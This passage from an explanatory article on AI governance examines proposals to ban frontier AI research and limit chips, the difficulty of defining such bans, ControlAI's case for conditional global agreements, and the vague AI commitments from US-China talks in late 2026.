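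Scher and colleagues agree with the objection and would restrict the research itself. They worry about steady progress, which would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might need few chips and escape the limits. They call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

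A ban on research is much harder to define than a limit on chips. The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes model designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting data, but excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. Developers have improved performance considerably by letting trained models reason for longer, and much of that work could fall outside the definition.

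The ban in *A Narrow Path* on AI systems that improve other AI systems raised a similar difficulty. When a reader called the ban too onerous, the authors replied that it covered only "found systems", which a computer finds by mathematical optimisation, and not systems that people write. The reader asked whether that included nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, and on the wording given it does.

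### What the United States and China have agreed

Some strong supporters of limits do not want one country to adopt them alone. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, opposes a US ban on new data centres because other countries could still develop superintelligence. It favours a global prohibition through conditional agreements, so that no country holds back while others continue.

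The two governments had agreed on much less by early December 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's article *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

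These reported commitments include no numbers and set no limits on training, chips or clusters. "Human control" is not an objective parameter either, so each government could claim to comply no matter what it built. The dialogue and the incident channel do resemble the transparency and confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues propose as a first stage, well before any limit on computing.
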